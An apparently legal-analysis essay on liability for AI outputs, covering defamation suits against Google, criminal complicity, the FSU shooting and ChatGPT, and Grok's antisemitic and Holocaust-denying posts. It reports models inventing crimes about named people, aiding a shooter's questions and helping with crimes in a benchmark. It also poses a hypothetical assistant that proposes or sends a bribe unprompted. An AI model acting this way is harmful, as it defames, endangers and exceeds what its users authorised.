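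That is a realistic description of a large company, but it could weaken the rule if courts took it too far. The rule prevents a plaintiff from proving a guilty mind by combining what different employees knew separately. Suppose a lawyer at Google knew that a claim about Starbuck was false, while an engineer who had never heard of him controlled the filter that could have blocked it. Neither has both the knowledge and the responsibility. Starbuck's case would be much stronger if the lawyer could have had the filter changed and chose to ignore the letter.

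The contents of the letters also matter because a letter denying that Starbuck was at the Capitol would not tell anyone at Google that a later story about a shooting was false. Starbuck might reply that after so many complaints the staff must have known that their models invented crimes about him, and that letting this continue was reckless. Judge Cason refused to treat general awareness that a model makes mistakes as fault, but knowing that it keeps making them about one named man is far more specific, and a company can act on that knowledge, if only by stopping the model from answering questions about him.

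A federal case in Illinois involves the same difficulty. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that contained no such claim. He says he complained three times and Google privately apologised for an unknown error. In September 2026 the judge let part of the suit proceed. Keene's amended complaint of 14 October, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), alleges that an overview repeated the life-sentence claim in June 2026, and that later overviews called him a drug and gun dealer and a former drug kingpin. The repeated claim is better evidence of fault than the newer ones, because by his account Google had known about it for a year.

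Google argued in that case that ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews convey facts, given the disclaimers (Mealey's' *Google* (2026)). The Illinois judge found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. The Munich court had rejected a similar argument about what users expect from overviews, though in a claim that did not depend on fault.

#### The model's "admission"

Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" intended to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google suspected that manipulative prompts had produced the answer. Judge Adams called the theory sensational but would not disregard it before discovery, when the parties must hand over evidence. The judge reasoned that, on a motion to dismiss, it was possible that the AI could review its own programming, had found that Google built it to defame people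 like Starbuck, and had reported this accurately.

The admission is very weak evidence. A model can normally report its developer's internal decisions only if they appeared in its training data, its instructions or documents it could look up, and nothing in the opinion suggests that they did. Without that information, it can still easily generate a confession, particularly if a user keeps asking for one. ChatGPT's assurance in *Mata* that an invented case was real was no better as evidence. There is no reason to trust a model more when its answer embarrasses the company that made it. The number of recipients may also be invented, although its seven digits make it look like a measurement.

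Starbuck could also try to use the admission against Google, because American courts generally allow a party's own earlier statements as evidence against it. If AI output containing accusations against him counts as Google's statement, he can argue that output containing the admission does too. That might get the admission in front of a jury, but it would not make the admission any more likely to be true.

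### Wolf River Electric and proof of loss

The law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not presume harm from defamation, so he had to allege it. He alleged emotional distress, including fear of an attack on his family, and Judge Adams accepted this. LTL LED, a Minnesota solar company that trades as Wolf River Electric, has more conventional evidence of harm.

The solar company's salespeople noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. Former customers told them that Google searches had turned up a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices (PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*). No government had ever sued the company. According to the company's complaint, Google's AI Overview cited numerous sources for the lawsuit, none of which mentioned one. It also describes a customer who pulled out of a $150,000 contract in March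 2025 after reading such claims, even though the chief executive had assured him they were false. The company estimates its total losses at $110 million to $210 million.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) presents Wolf River's case as considerably stronger than earlier ones, because the company does not appear to be a public figure and seems able to prove financial loss. If it is a private figure, it would need to show only negligence to recover for losses it can prove. To recover presumed damages, even a private plaintiff may need to show actual malice when the statement concerns a public matter, as a statement about an attorney general's lawsuit surely does.

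So far the courts have ruled only on where to hear the case. Google moved it from state to federal court in June 2025, almost three months after receiving a letter that put the plaintiff's losses at $24.7 million. The deadline was 30 days, so a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts in January 2026. It appears not to have reached trial.

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have awarded damages for a model's defamatory output. Volokh, writing in Reason, counted at least nine American defamation claims of this kind. OpenAI won the one that reached a judgment on the evidence, Meta settled another, and Battle's claim against Microsoft went to arbitration.

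### What discovery or a trial could settle

In *Starbuck*, Google's records are a far better source than the AI's estimate for how many people received the 22 outputs and what warnings appeared beside them. Starbuck's lawyer has acknowledged that someone would have to identify and question the two people who approached Starbuck. The letters to the legal department will show which claims Google knew about, and internal emails may show who read the letters and whether that person could have had the claims blocked. The full conversation would show how much prompting it took to get the AI's "admission".

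A trial in the Wolf River case could test Volokh's idea of negligent design. A jury would have to decide whether Google should have compared each overview with the pages it cited, and what such a check would have cost. It would also have to decide how many customers left because of the overview.

Evidence about letters and filters will not determine whether a model's output is legally Google's statement. Google conceded the point only for its motion to dismiss and can still contest it. If it does, and the case does not settle first, a Delaware court will have to rule on the question, which Judge Adams did not have to decide.

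## Criminal advice: who counsels or aids the crime

If Brian Lee is a private person, he can win a defamation case by showing that someone at the company was careless. But carelessness almost never makes a person a party to someone else's crime. A person can be criminally liable for contributing to a crime through solicitation, aiding and abetting, or the use of an innocent agent, and each of these depends on what that person knew or wanted.

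### Solicitation, aiding and the innocent agent

Solicitation is asking or urging another person to commit a crime. Under the Model Penal Code, on which many American states have based their criminal law, the solicitor must have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime. He is guilty as soon as he asks, even if the other person refuses.

A person who aids and abets a crime, by helping or encouraging someone else to commit or attempt it, is guilty of that crime too. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that aiding and abetting requires an act that furthers the crime and an intent to facilitate it. The help can be small. In 1894 Alabama's highest court found that a judge had aided a killing by stopping a telegram that would have warned the victim, even though the victim might have died anyway.

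Courts have disagreed about helpers who know about a crime but do not care whether it happens. The American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1938 that an accomplice must take part in the crime and wish to bring it about. An English court was stricter in 1958, when it upheld the conviction of the National Coal Board because a weighbridge clerk had knowingly let an overloaded lorry onto the road. The 1967 California case *People v. Lauria* is closer to a chatbot company's position. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. The court would not infer that he intended to promote their trade, since he charged them no more than anyone else and they were a small part of his business. But it suggested that knowledge might be enough if the crime were serious.

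An innocent agent is someone who carries out a crime without knowing it, such as a nurse who gives a patient poison that a murderer has labelled as medicine. The law treats the murderer as having given the poison himself and considers his state of mind, not the nurse's.

A human consultant who wrote the bribery plan in version A, knowing what the manager wanted it for, would be an accomplice once the manager made the offer. The assistant's output is the same kind of help, but nobody at the software firm or the developer knows about the conversation. In version B the output resembles solicitation because it proposes a crime to someone who had not thought of one, but no person has the purpose that solicitation requires.

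Replacing the consultant with an AI assistant also changes the manager's legal position. If he asks a consultant to help him plan a bribe, he may be guilty of solicitation, and if the consultant agrees, both may be guilty of conspiracy. Solicitation and conspiracy each require another person, so a manager who asks the assistant for a plan and then backs out before acting on it may have committed no crime.

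The innocent-agent rule applies if the assistant can send email and the manager tells it to make the offer. The manager has bribed the official, much as if he had sent a courier with a sealed envelope. But if nobody told the assistant to make the offer, and it did so because the firm had instructed it to put winning first, there may be no guilty person behind the innocent agent.

### How often models help

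Wang and colleagues measured how often models help with crimes. Help is one of the two elements of complicity, and it can occur without the other, a guilty mind. For their benchmark, EVIL, they turned court judgments into first-person accounts of an offence and paired these with 50 kinds of criminal intent, such as looking for tools or preparing an excuse for afterwards. A language model graded each reply by answering fixed questions, such as whether the reply contained any assistance or advice, and people checked a sample of the grades.

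GPT-4o gave unlawful help about 43% of the time overall, but the rate varied widely by offence. The models compared in detail helped more with non-violent crimes than with violent ones, and more with crimes against society than with crimes against people or property. In the Chinese cases, where the judgments gave the sentence, these models also helped more with minor crimes than with serious ones. On average across all the models, fewer than half the requests about harbouring offenders got a safe reply, as did fewer than 60% of those about drugs, smuggling or illegal gambling. A bribery plan is non-violent and harms the public, so the manager would be asking for a kind of help that these models gave fairly readily.

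Safe replies were not always useful. Llama 3.1 had the best safety scores, but only about 1% of its replies included a responsible warning or any guidance. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on widely used safety datasets, but the most common method often made the models less safe, and an alternative helped only a little. A plaintiff who argues that a company should have trained its model on more safety data would have to address that result.

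The team borrowed the term "complicit" from criminal law but applied it to any reply that helps, regardless of what anyone knew. Some requests also concern false excuses for a crime already committed, and American law generally treats that kind of help as a separate offence from aiding and abetting. Nobody appears to have published results on this benchmark for models released in 2026, though somewhat newer models also differed widely from one another in the 2026 simulation in which a chief executive ordered a cover-up.

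A developer that reads such figures knows that its model will help with some crimes, but not which crimes or who will commit them. The central difficulty in the proposals and cases that follow is whether that kind of knowledge can ever make the developer guilty.

### Hallevy's three models

In 2010 the Israeli law professor Gabriel Hallevy proposed three models of criminal liability for offences that involve AI. Under his perpetration-via-another model, the AI system is an innocent agent, and the programmer or user who exploited it is liable as the perpetrator. The model applies easily when one of them wanted the crime. It adds little where a chatbot only gives advice, because the user then commits the crime himself.

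The natural-probable-consequence model covers programmers and users who did not want the offence but should have foreseen it. According to Hallevy, those who were merely careless are guilty only if the law punishes a negligent form of the offence, but those who were already using the system for one crime when it committed another are guilty of the second as if they had intended it. In version B the software firm's staff were at most careless, and there is no offence of negligent bribery, so they would not be guilty under this model.

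Critics object that the rule convicts people of intentional crimes they only ought to have foreseen. The Model Penal Code leaves it out, and in *R v Jogee* (2016) the UK Supreme Court abandoned a related English rule under which foreseeing an accomplice's further crime was enough to be guilty of it. Hallevy's model relies on a doctrine that has been losing support as a basis for convicting human accomplices.

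His direct-liability model would convict the AI system itself. He argues that a system can have knowledge, in the sense that it receives and processes facts, and a purpose, in the sense that it works towards a goal. He suggests deletion in place of the death penalty and a period out of use in place of prison. His account of knowledge is weak, since a burglar alarm also receives and processes facts. Butlin and Viebahn's argument that nothing is bad for a system without interests also applies to deletion, and the company could keep running other copies. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch examined the idea in 2019 and thought that punishing AI could be made coherent, but that civil liability and modest changes to the law for human defendants would work better.

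### Bribery law and the running example

Suppose the official in the example works for a foreign government. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act forbids American companies, companies listed in the United States and people acting there to corruptly offer a foreign official anything of value to win business. Such an offer breaks the law even if the official refuses it. The manager would be guilty in both versions, because guilt does not depend on who thought of the bribe. He could not plead entrapment in version B, because that defence requires that the government induced the crime.

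His employer would probably be guilty too. American law attributes an employee's crime to the company if he committed it in the course of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The software firm made no offer, so it could be guilty only as an accomplice, and only if somebody there intended to help. A standing instruction to put winning above everything else could be evidence of that intent if its author hoped the assistant would propose bribes. If he merely failed to think about bribes, he was careless but did not intend to help.

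Under section 7 of the UK Bribery Act 2010, a company that does business in the UK commits an offence if a person "associated" with it bribes someone to get business for it, even if the company itself had no guilty mind. Its only defence is to prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent such bribery. Under section 8, an associated person is anyone who performs services for the company or on its behalf, and the law presumes that employees do. The manager is an employee, so his company would be guilty in both versions unless it proved this defence.

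The assistant does matter to that defence. Government guidance tells companies to assess their bribery risks, train their staff and monitor how well their procedures work. A company that gave its procurement team an assistant without checking how it answered questions about winning contracts would have trouble explaining the omission, especially in version B. Similarly, since September 2024 the US Justice Department's guidance on compliance programmes has told prosecutors deciding how to treat a company to consider how it manages the risks of the AI it uses.

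Suppose the assistant emails the official and offers the bribe without anyone's knowledge. It would not be an associated person, even though it performs services for the company in the everyday sense and section 8 looks at all the circumstances rather than job titles. English statutes use "person" to include companies and other bodies, but software is neither. Section 7 also applies only if the associated person is guilty of bribery or would be if prosecuted, and bribery requires an intention or knowledge that the assistant may not have.

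A prosecutor might instead argue that the software firm is the associated person, since it is a legal person and may perform services for the bidder. But the firm would itself have to have committed bribery, so the missing intention would still be a problem. The bidder could therefore gain a contract through a bribe that section 7 does not cover, although Parliament designed the section for companies that benefit from bribes their directors never knew about.

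### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men and wounded several others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, who has pleaded not guilty. They also obtained the logs of his conversations with ChatGPT.

The fullest public account of those conversations is in *Complaint* (2026), which Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the dead men, filed against OpenAI and Ikner on 10 May 2026. She alleges that over several months Ikner discussed his loneliness, extremist politics and earlier shootings with ChatGPT. She says he also asked about weapons, the campus and news coverage of such attacks, and that he asked some of his last questions on the day of the attack. She alleges ChatGPT flattered him, encouraged his delusions and never passed the conversations to a human. The passages she quotes at length are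 factual answers to his questions and do not urge him to do anything, so they support her allegation of help better than her allegation of encouragement.

#### The criminal investigation

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI on 21 April 2026. His office cited the state's rule that anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it. The announcement did not mention intent, but Florida's standard jury instruction requires that the defendant consciously intended the criminal act to be done and said or did something that was meant to help and did help.

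Uthmeier skipped over the same requirement when he said ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. At his press conference, which Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* describes, he spoke of "a person on the other end of that screen". His comparison assumes that this person has a guilty mind. Someone who remembered months of conversation, realised what Ikner was planning and carried on helping would probably be guilty, but a librarian who answered the same questions one at a time, without suspecting anything, would not be.

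The subpoena better reflects what prosecutors need. It covers OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats of harm and on reporting crimes to the police, as well as organisation charts and lists of the employees who worked on ChatGPT. An investigator could use these records to look for a human being who knew something. In September, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) reported that the office was examining how much executives knew about the crimes and what they had intended. By then the investigation also covered the murders of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, because the main suspect had used ChatGPT.

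Uthmeier also says that OpenAI should at least have alerted the police to Ikner's questions. That may be a fair criticism, but failing to report a crime does not normally make anyone an accomplice to it.

Combining what different employees knew would not prove intent either. In 1987 a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine employees' knowledge in a case against the Bank of New England, which had failed to file reports of large cash transactions. This method might show that a company knew of a plan, but it cannot show that the company wanted the plan to succeed. Prosecutors might do better with manslaughter by culpable negligence, which in Florida requires reckless disregard for human life rather than intent to kill. They would then have to show that OpenAI's conduct caused the deaths even though someone else chose to shoot.

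#### The civil suits

The victims' lawyers have avoided the problem by not suing for aiding and abetting. States Newsroom lists Joshi's claims against OpenAI as negligence, gross negligence, and negligent and defective design. One of her lawyers nevertheless called ChatGPT Ikner's "co-conspirator", and the *Complaint* says the conversations amounted to "co-conspiring". A conspiracy is an agreement between people who understand what they are agreeing to. Joshi mainly alleges almost the opposite, that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" or that OpenAI never designed it to.

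That allegation suits a negligence claim well. Joshi lists precautions she says were feasible, including filters on prompts and outputs, software that classifies a user's intent, and human review of dangerous conversations. She also argues in advance that Section 230 should not protect OpenAI, mainly because ChatGPT communicates with users directly and OpenAI is responsible for developing the information.

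Elizabeth Mall, a bystander whom the gunman injured, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July. Her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) focuses on features that OpenAI's engineers can adjust, such as how much the model flatters users and remembers about them. Mall argues that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could give advice on committing crimes, and that Ikner could not have carried out the attack without it. The second claim will be hard to prove if the same information was available elsewhere. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that Reese Gourley, another survivor, sued in August.

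Florida has also brought its own civil case. On 1 June, Attorney General James Uthmeier's office announced that it was suing OpenAI and Altman for deceptive practices (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that Uthmeier made a further filing later that month to stop OpenAI's development work.

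#### OpenAI's defences

An OpenAI spokeswoman, quoted in Schneider (2026), *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*, said that ChatGPT gave factual replies that anyone could have found online and did not encourage harm. If the logs contain no encouragement, that matters. The availability of the information is a weaker argument, because help counts in complicity law even if the offender could have managed without it, as in the Alabama judge's case. OpenAI also calls ChatGPT a "general-purpose tool", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. This bears more directly on intent, since a company that serves everyone alike is less likely to want any particular customer's crime to succeed.

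OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi alleges in the complaint that the conversations as a whole would have alerted "any thinking human". That is plausible, but apparently no human read them before the shooting. Mall quotes OpenAI as saying that it sends conversations about planned violence to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the user or refer the case to the police. If a reviewer had seen these conversations and let them continue, a court could examine what that person knew. The plaintiffs' grievance is that no reviewer saw them, which supports a claim that OpenAI was careless but weakens any charge that it knowingly helped.

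Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports different allegations in a Californian case. A woman identified as Jane Doe says that OpenAI had once deactivated her stalker's account after flagging him for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". She claims that it knew he was dangerous but did not warn the people named in his chats or keep him off the service. If she is right, OpenAI had a warning about one particular man. That is much closer to what complicity requires, but it would not show that anyone wanted to help him.

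OpenAI's argument about duty starts from the general rule that nobody has to protect strangers from a third person's crime. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California made an exception for therapists whose patients threaten an identifiable victim, but a Florida appeals court declined to follow it in 1991. Joshi has a better argument under a separate line of Florida cases, which hold that someone whose own conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk has a duty to take care. She alleges that ChatGPT created such a zone. The judge would then have to decide whether OpenAI created the danger or only failed to notice a danger that someone else created.

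OpenAI also invokes free speech. Joshi replies that the First Amendment cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If the court finds that the output is protected speech, the two sides will probably argue over earlier cases about a murder manual and a nightclub attack.

### Rice v. Paladin and Twitter v. Taamneh

In 1993 a contract killer in Maryland murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. He had followed instructions in *Hit Man*, a book that Paladin Enterprises published and sold by mail order. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting. To get a quick ruling on the First Amendment, Paladin conceded for the purposes of its motion that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan murders, and that the book had helped this killer. The trial judge ruled for Paladin, but the Court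 of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). The court held that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher who intentionally helps murderers, even if it helps them only with words. Paladin settled in 1999, before a trial, and stopped selling the book.

Joshi needs *Rice* for the principle that factual instructions can be unlawful help, but OpenAI can cite its treatment of intent. The appeals court said a jury could have inferred Paladin's intent from the book and its marketing even without the concession, because the book had so little lawful use. ChatGPT, by contrast, has hundreds of millions of users with lawful purposes. The court also thought the First Amendment might bar liability where a publisher merely foresees or knows that readers could misuse its information. That possibility is a serious obstacle to negligence claims and gives Joshi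 a strong reason to argue that her case concerns ChatGPT's design or that its output is not speech.

OpenAI's preferred precedent is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law against knowingly giving substantial assistance to terrorism. The companies knew that Islamic State supporters used their platforms to recruit and raise money. A unanimous Supreme Court held that this was not enough to make them liable. The companies had treated these users like everyone else, their recommendation software handled all content the same way, and nothing linked the companies closely to the attack. The Court compared them to telephone companies, which do not become accomplices when criminals make calls.

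The decision interprets a federal statute, so it does not control claims under Florida law, but the Court based its reasoning on general principles of aiding and abetting. It applied them again in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), where it rejected the Mexican government's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to traffickers. Even if the makers knew that some dealers would break the law, that did not show they wanted the dealers to do so.

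ChatGPT's part in a crime can be larger than Twitter's. Twitter carried messages that terrorists had written, while ChatGPT writes a new answer to each question and can adapt it to what the user has already revealed. The passages in *Taamneh* that most help a plaintiff say that very substantial help can make up for weaker evidence of knowledge, and leave room for cases in which a company provides an ordinary service in an unusual way or sells especially dangerous goods. But OpenAI has a stronger position than Twitter on knowledge. Twitter at least knew that a particular organisation was using its service, whereas OpenAI says that it knew nothing of Ikner's plans, and even very substantial help from ChatGPT does not by itself show that any person knew what the help was for.

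*Taamneh* would be less help to the company in Jane Doe's case, or to a deployer whose staff had read a user's plan and left his account open. It would also do little for a company that advertised a model for committing crimes. That company would resemble Paladin, and a prosecutor could prove its intent from the advertisements without examining the model's outputs.

As of early December 2026, Florida did not appear to have charged OpenAI or anyone who works there, and no ruling on the motion to dismiss Joshi's suit appeared to have been published.

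On 8 September, Uthmeier proposed changing the law to create criminal penalties for companies that own, control or distribute an AI product that takes part in a crime. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that the targets would include companies with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. Courts could fine a company, order it to pay victims, require outside monitoring or suspend its business in the state. Lawmakers will not consider a bill before March 2027 unless the governor or legislature calls a special session.

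MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026) quotes Uthmeier's claim, made in support of the proposal, that AI "picks the hour, chooses the place". By Joshi's account, Ikner named the place himself when he asked about it. The proposal's main weakness is that, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), his office did not say what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove. If they had to prove none, a developer would commit a crime whenever its model helped with one, and Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that this could happen very often. Section 7 of the Bribery Act also requires no guilty mind in the company, but it gives the company a defence if it proves that it took adequate precautions. A Florida bill without such a defence would punish careful and reckless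 developers for the same offence.

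## Incitement and hate speech written by a model

Someone who gives advice on a crime helps a person who may already have decided to commit it, whereas an inciter tries to get other people to act or to hate. The law punishes the inciter for what he urges even if nobody follows. Most incitement offences also require an audience, which a private chat lacks. Grok has an audience on X, where anyone can tag it in a post and its answer appears publicly under its own name.

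### The American test and the word "directed"

Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, invited a television reporter to a rally in 1964 and said on camera that his group might take revenge on the government. An Ohio court convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

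The test protects much violent talk. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court reversed the conviction of a protester who had told a crowd that they would take the street later, because he had not addressed anyone in particular and "later" did not suggest imminent action.

The word "directed" refers to what the speaker intends. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threats, the Court explained that the First Amendment bars civil or criminal liability for incitement unless the speaker intended his words to produce imminent disorder. If a man has a model write a call to storm a building and reads it to a crowd outside, he is the one who directs the words toward disorder. If a model posts the same call on its own, probably nobody has directed it toward disorder, because nobody intended a riot.

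A court could judge the words alone, since a sentence like "storm the building now" is obviously meant to get people to storm it. Ayres and Balkin's objective standards tend to support this approach, but *Counterman* seems to rule it out wherever the First Amendment applies. The Amendment might not apply if the output isn't speech, a possibility Judge Conway left open in *Garcia*. Even then, a prosecutor would need an offence to charge, and that offence may itself require intent, as the federal Anti-Riot Act does.

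American law has no general offence of hate speech or Holocaust denial, so a post that is lawful in Texas can be a crime in Paris.

### What European law punishes

A 2008 European Union decision requires member states to punish anyone who intentionally and publicly incites violence or hatred against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. It also covers people who publicly deny genocides, including the Holocaust, in a way likely to incite such violence or hatred. The violence need not be imminent. National laws differ in what they add, and the United Kingdom has its own rules.

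| Country | What the law punishes | State of mind | Whether a company can commit the offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Urging imminent lawless action that is likely to follow | Intent to produce that action | Yes, normally through an employee who has the intent |
| France | Publicly inciting discrimination, hatred or violence against a group; publicly denying the Nazis' crimes against humanity | Intent, which courts usually infer from the words | Generally no |
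| Germany | Inciting hatred or violence against a group, or publicly denying the Nazi genocide, in a way that could disturb the public peace | Intent, which includes accepting a risk one has recognised | No, but the authorities can fine it for a manager's offence |
| England and Wales | Publishing threatening, abusive or insulting material | Intent to stir up racial hatred, or no such intent if hatred is likely to result | Yes |

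The German and English rules come closest to covering a company whose model writes hate speech. In Germany, a manager who realised that the model might post hatred, and accepted that risk, could have the necessary intent without wanting it to happen. In England, a publisher who did not intend to stir up hatred has a defence if he was unaware of the content and had no reason to suspect its nature. A developer can plausibly say it was unaware, because nobody there reads a post before it appears, but each incident makes it harder to prove that it had no reason to suspect.

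The EU decision also requires member states to make companies liable when a senior person commits one of these offences for the company's benefit, or when poor supervision lets a subordinate commit one. Both rules apply only if a human committed the offence. The British rule on bribes by an "associated" person has the same limit.

### Grok's posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted a series of antisemitic replies on X. They began after an account in the name of Cindy Steinberg mocked children killed by a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes replies claiming that people with surnames like Steinberg repeatedly appeared in anti-white activism. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with the problem, Grok answered Hitler, and in a further reply it approved of rounding people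 up. In other posts, Grok embraced the name "MechaHitler". xAI stopped Grok's text replies that evening.

Elon Musk, who owns xAI and X, wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. That explanation places much of the responsibility on users, and it has some basis because the question about Hitler was leading. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references appeared without such prompting.

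xAI's own account, which Engadget quotes at length, blames the company's instructions. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update brought an outdated set of instructions back into use, and they stayed live for 16 hours. Staff then ran experiments to find out which lines had done the damage. One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, this made Grok reinforce whatever hatred was already in a thread.

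None of those lines is an instruction to praise Hitler, so they are weak evidence that anyone at xAI intended it and much better evidence of carelessness. Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, but this line was not among those the company later blamed. In May, Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to questions about baseball and taxes. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the instructions and promised that employees would no longer be able to alter them without review. By July, the company therefore had good reason to know that a few words in the instructions could fill a public account with hateful posts.

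xAI published its apology on Grok's account. The same name and picture therefore appeared above the model's posts about Hitler and above the company's statement about them. Readers had little reason to think that one came from the company and the other from nobody, which supports the Hamburg court's decision to attribute a post on that account to xAI.

Under *Brandenburg*, the posts were almost certainly lawful, because they praised what a dead dictator would do and did not tell readers to do anything immediately. European prosecutors would have a stronger case that the words were unlawful, because endorsing persecution of people with Jewish surnames can incite hatred without calling for a riot. They would still have to find a person with the necessary state of mind.

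### The Turkish court order

A Turkish court was the first to act against Grok's posts. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace blocked some of them on 9 July for insulting President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. Ankara's chief prosecutor also opened an investigation, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025).

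Reports differ on how much the court blocked. AP's *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok* (2025) describes a ban on access to the chatbot from Turkey. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* reports that the authorities never implemented the general ban and that a separate ruling covered 50 posts. In September 2025, another order covered Grok's entire X account on grounds of national security and public order, but it had not taken effect when bne IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* appeared.

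The judges could block the posts without deciding who had insulted the president. The prosecutor needs someone to charge, because insulting the president is a crime punishable by imprisonment. The users had asked questions, and a user who did not ask for vulgar replies can hardly be guilty of insulting the president because Grok produced them. Bianet attributes the posts to a temporary change in Grok's content filters. That would point to xAI's staff, but the prosecutor would have to show that they meant to insult someone. Blocking is easier for a government, but it suppresses legitimate criticism of a president as effectively as it suppresses incitement.

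### The French investigation

The French case began in January 2025 with complaints about X's algorithm, not Grok. A member of parliament and a senior official said the algorithm might be serving foreign interference. The Paris prosecutor's office assigned the investigation to the gendarmerie on 9 July, and Parquet de Paris (2025) names both the company and individuals as targets.

Grok became part of the case in November 2025, after its account told a user in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus, a false claim that Holocaust deniers have repeated for decades. The Auschwitz Memorial objected publicly, and Grok's later answers on the subject appeared accurate, according to an AP report in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025). The campaigning groups LDH and SOS Racisme announced a criminal complaint in *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme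 sur le réseau social X* (2025). They called the post predictable, given how X sets its algorithms and how little it moderates. Predictability would support a claim of negligence, but denying the Holocaust is an intentional offence. The prosecutors added the post to their investigation and told AFP they would analyse how the AI works, as Justice Info's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reports.

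On 3 February 2026, investigators searched X's Paris offices. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* that prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, as the platform's managers at the time of the events. Neither attended the interviews on 20 April. Officials said they had "taken note" of the absences, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026).

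The prosecutors then handed the case to investigating judges. In its 7 May announcement, Parquet de Paris (2026) asks the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies (X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings) under formal investigation. This status means a judge sees serious or consistent evidence against a suspect, but the case can still end without a trial. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explains that if the suspects don't respond to a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that also places them under formal investigation. X denies any wrongdoing, and Musk has called the investigation politically motivated.

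As of early December 2026, no decision by the judges on that request appears to be public. The last reported development is in *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026), a 28 August article about Johanna Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who heads the Paris cybercrime section. In a book due out that September, she repeated the call to place Musk under formal investigation.

#### Who denied the Holocaust

Most of the nine counts in the May announcement concern sexual images and the handling of data. The last is denial of a crime against humanity, "facilitated" by Grok. The word "facilitated" treats Grok as a means and leaves open who used it. Davies (2026), in *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France*, describes the count as complicity in a denial by Grok. That would make Grok the main offender, but software cannot commit an offence, and without an offence there can be no accomplice. The prosecutors were more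 careful in the list of offences they published in February (Parquet de Paris, 2026), where they alleged complicity for the images of child abuse but not for the denial.

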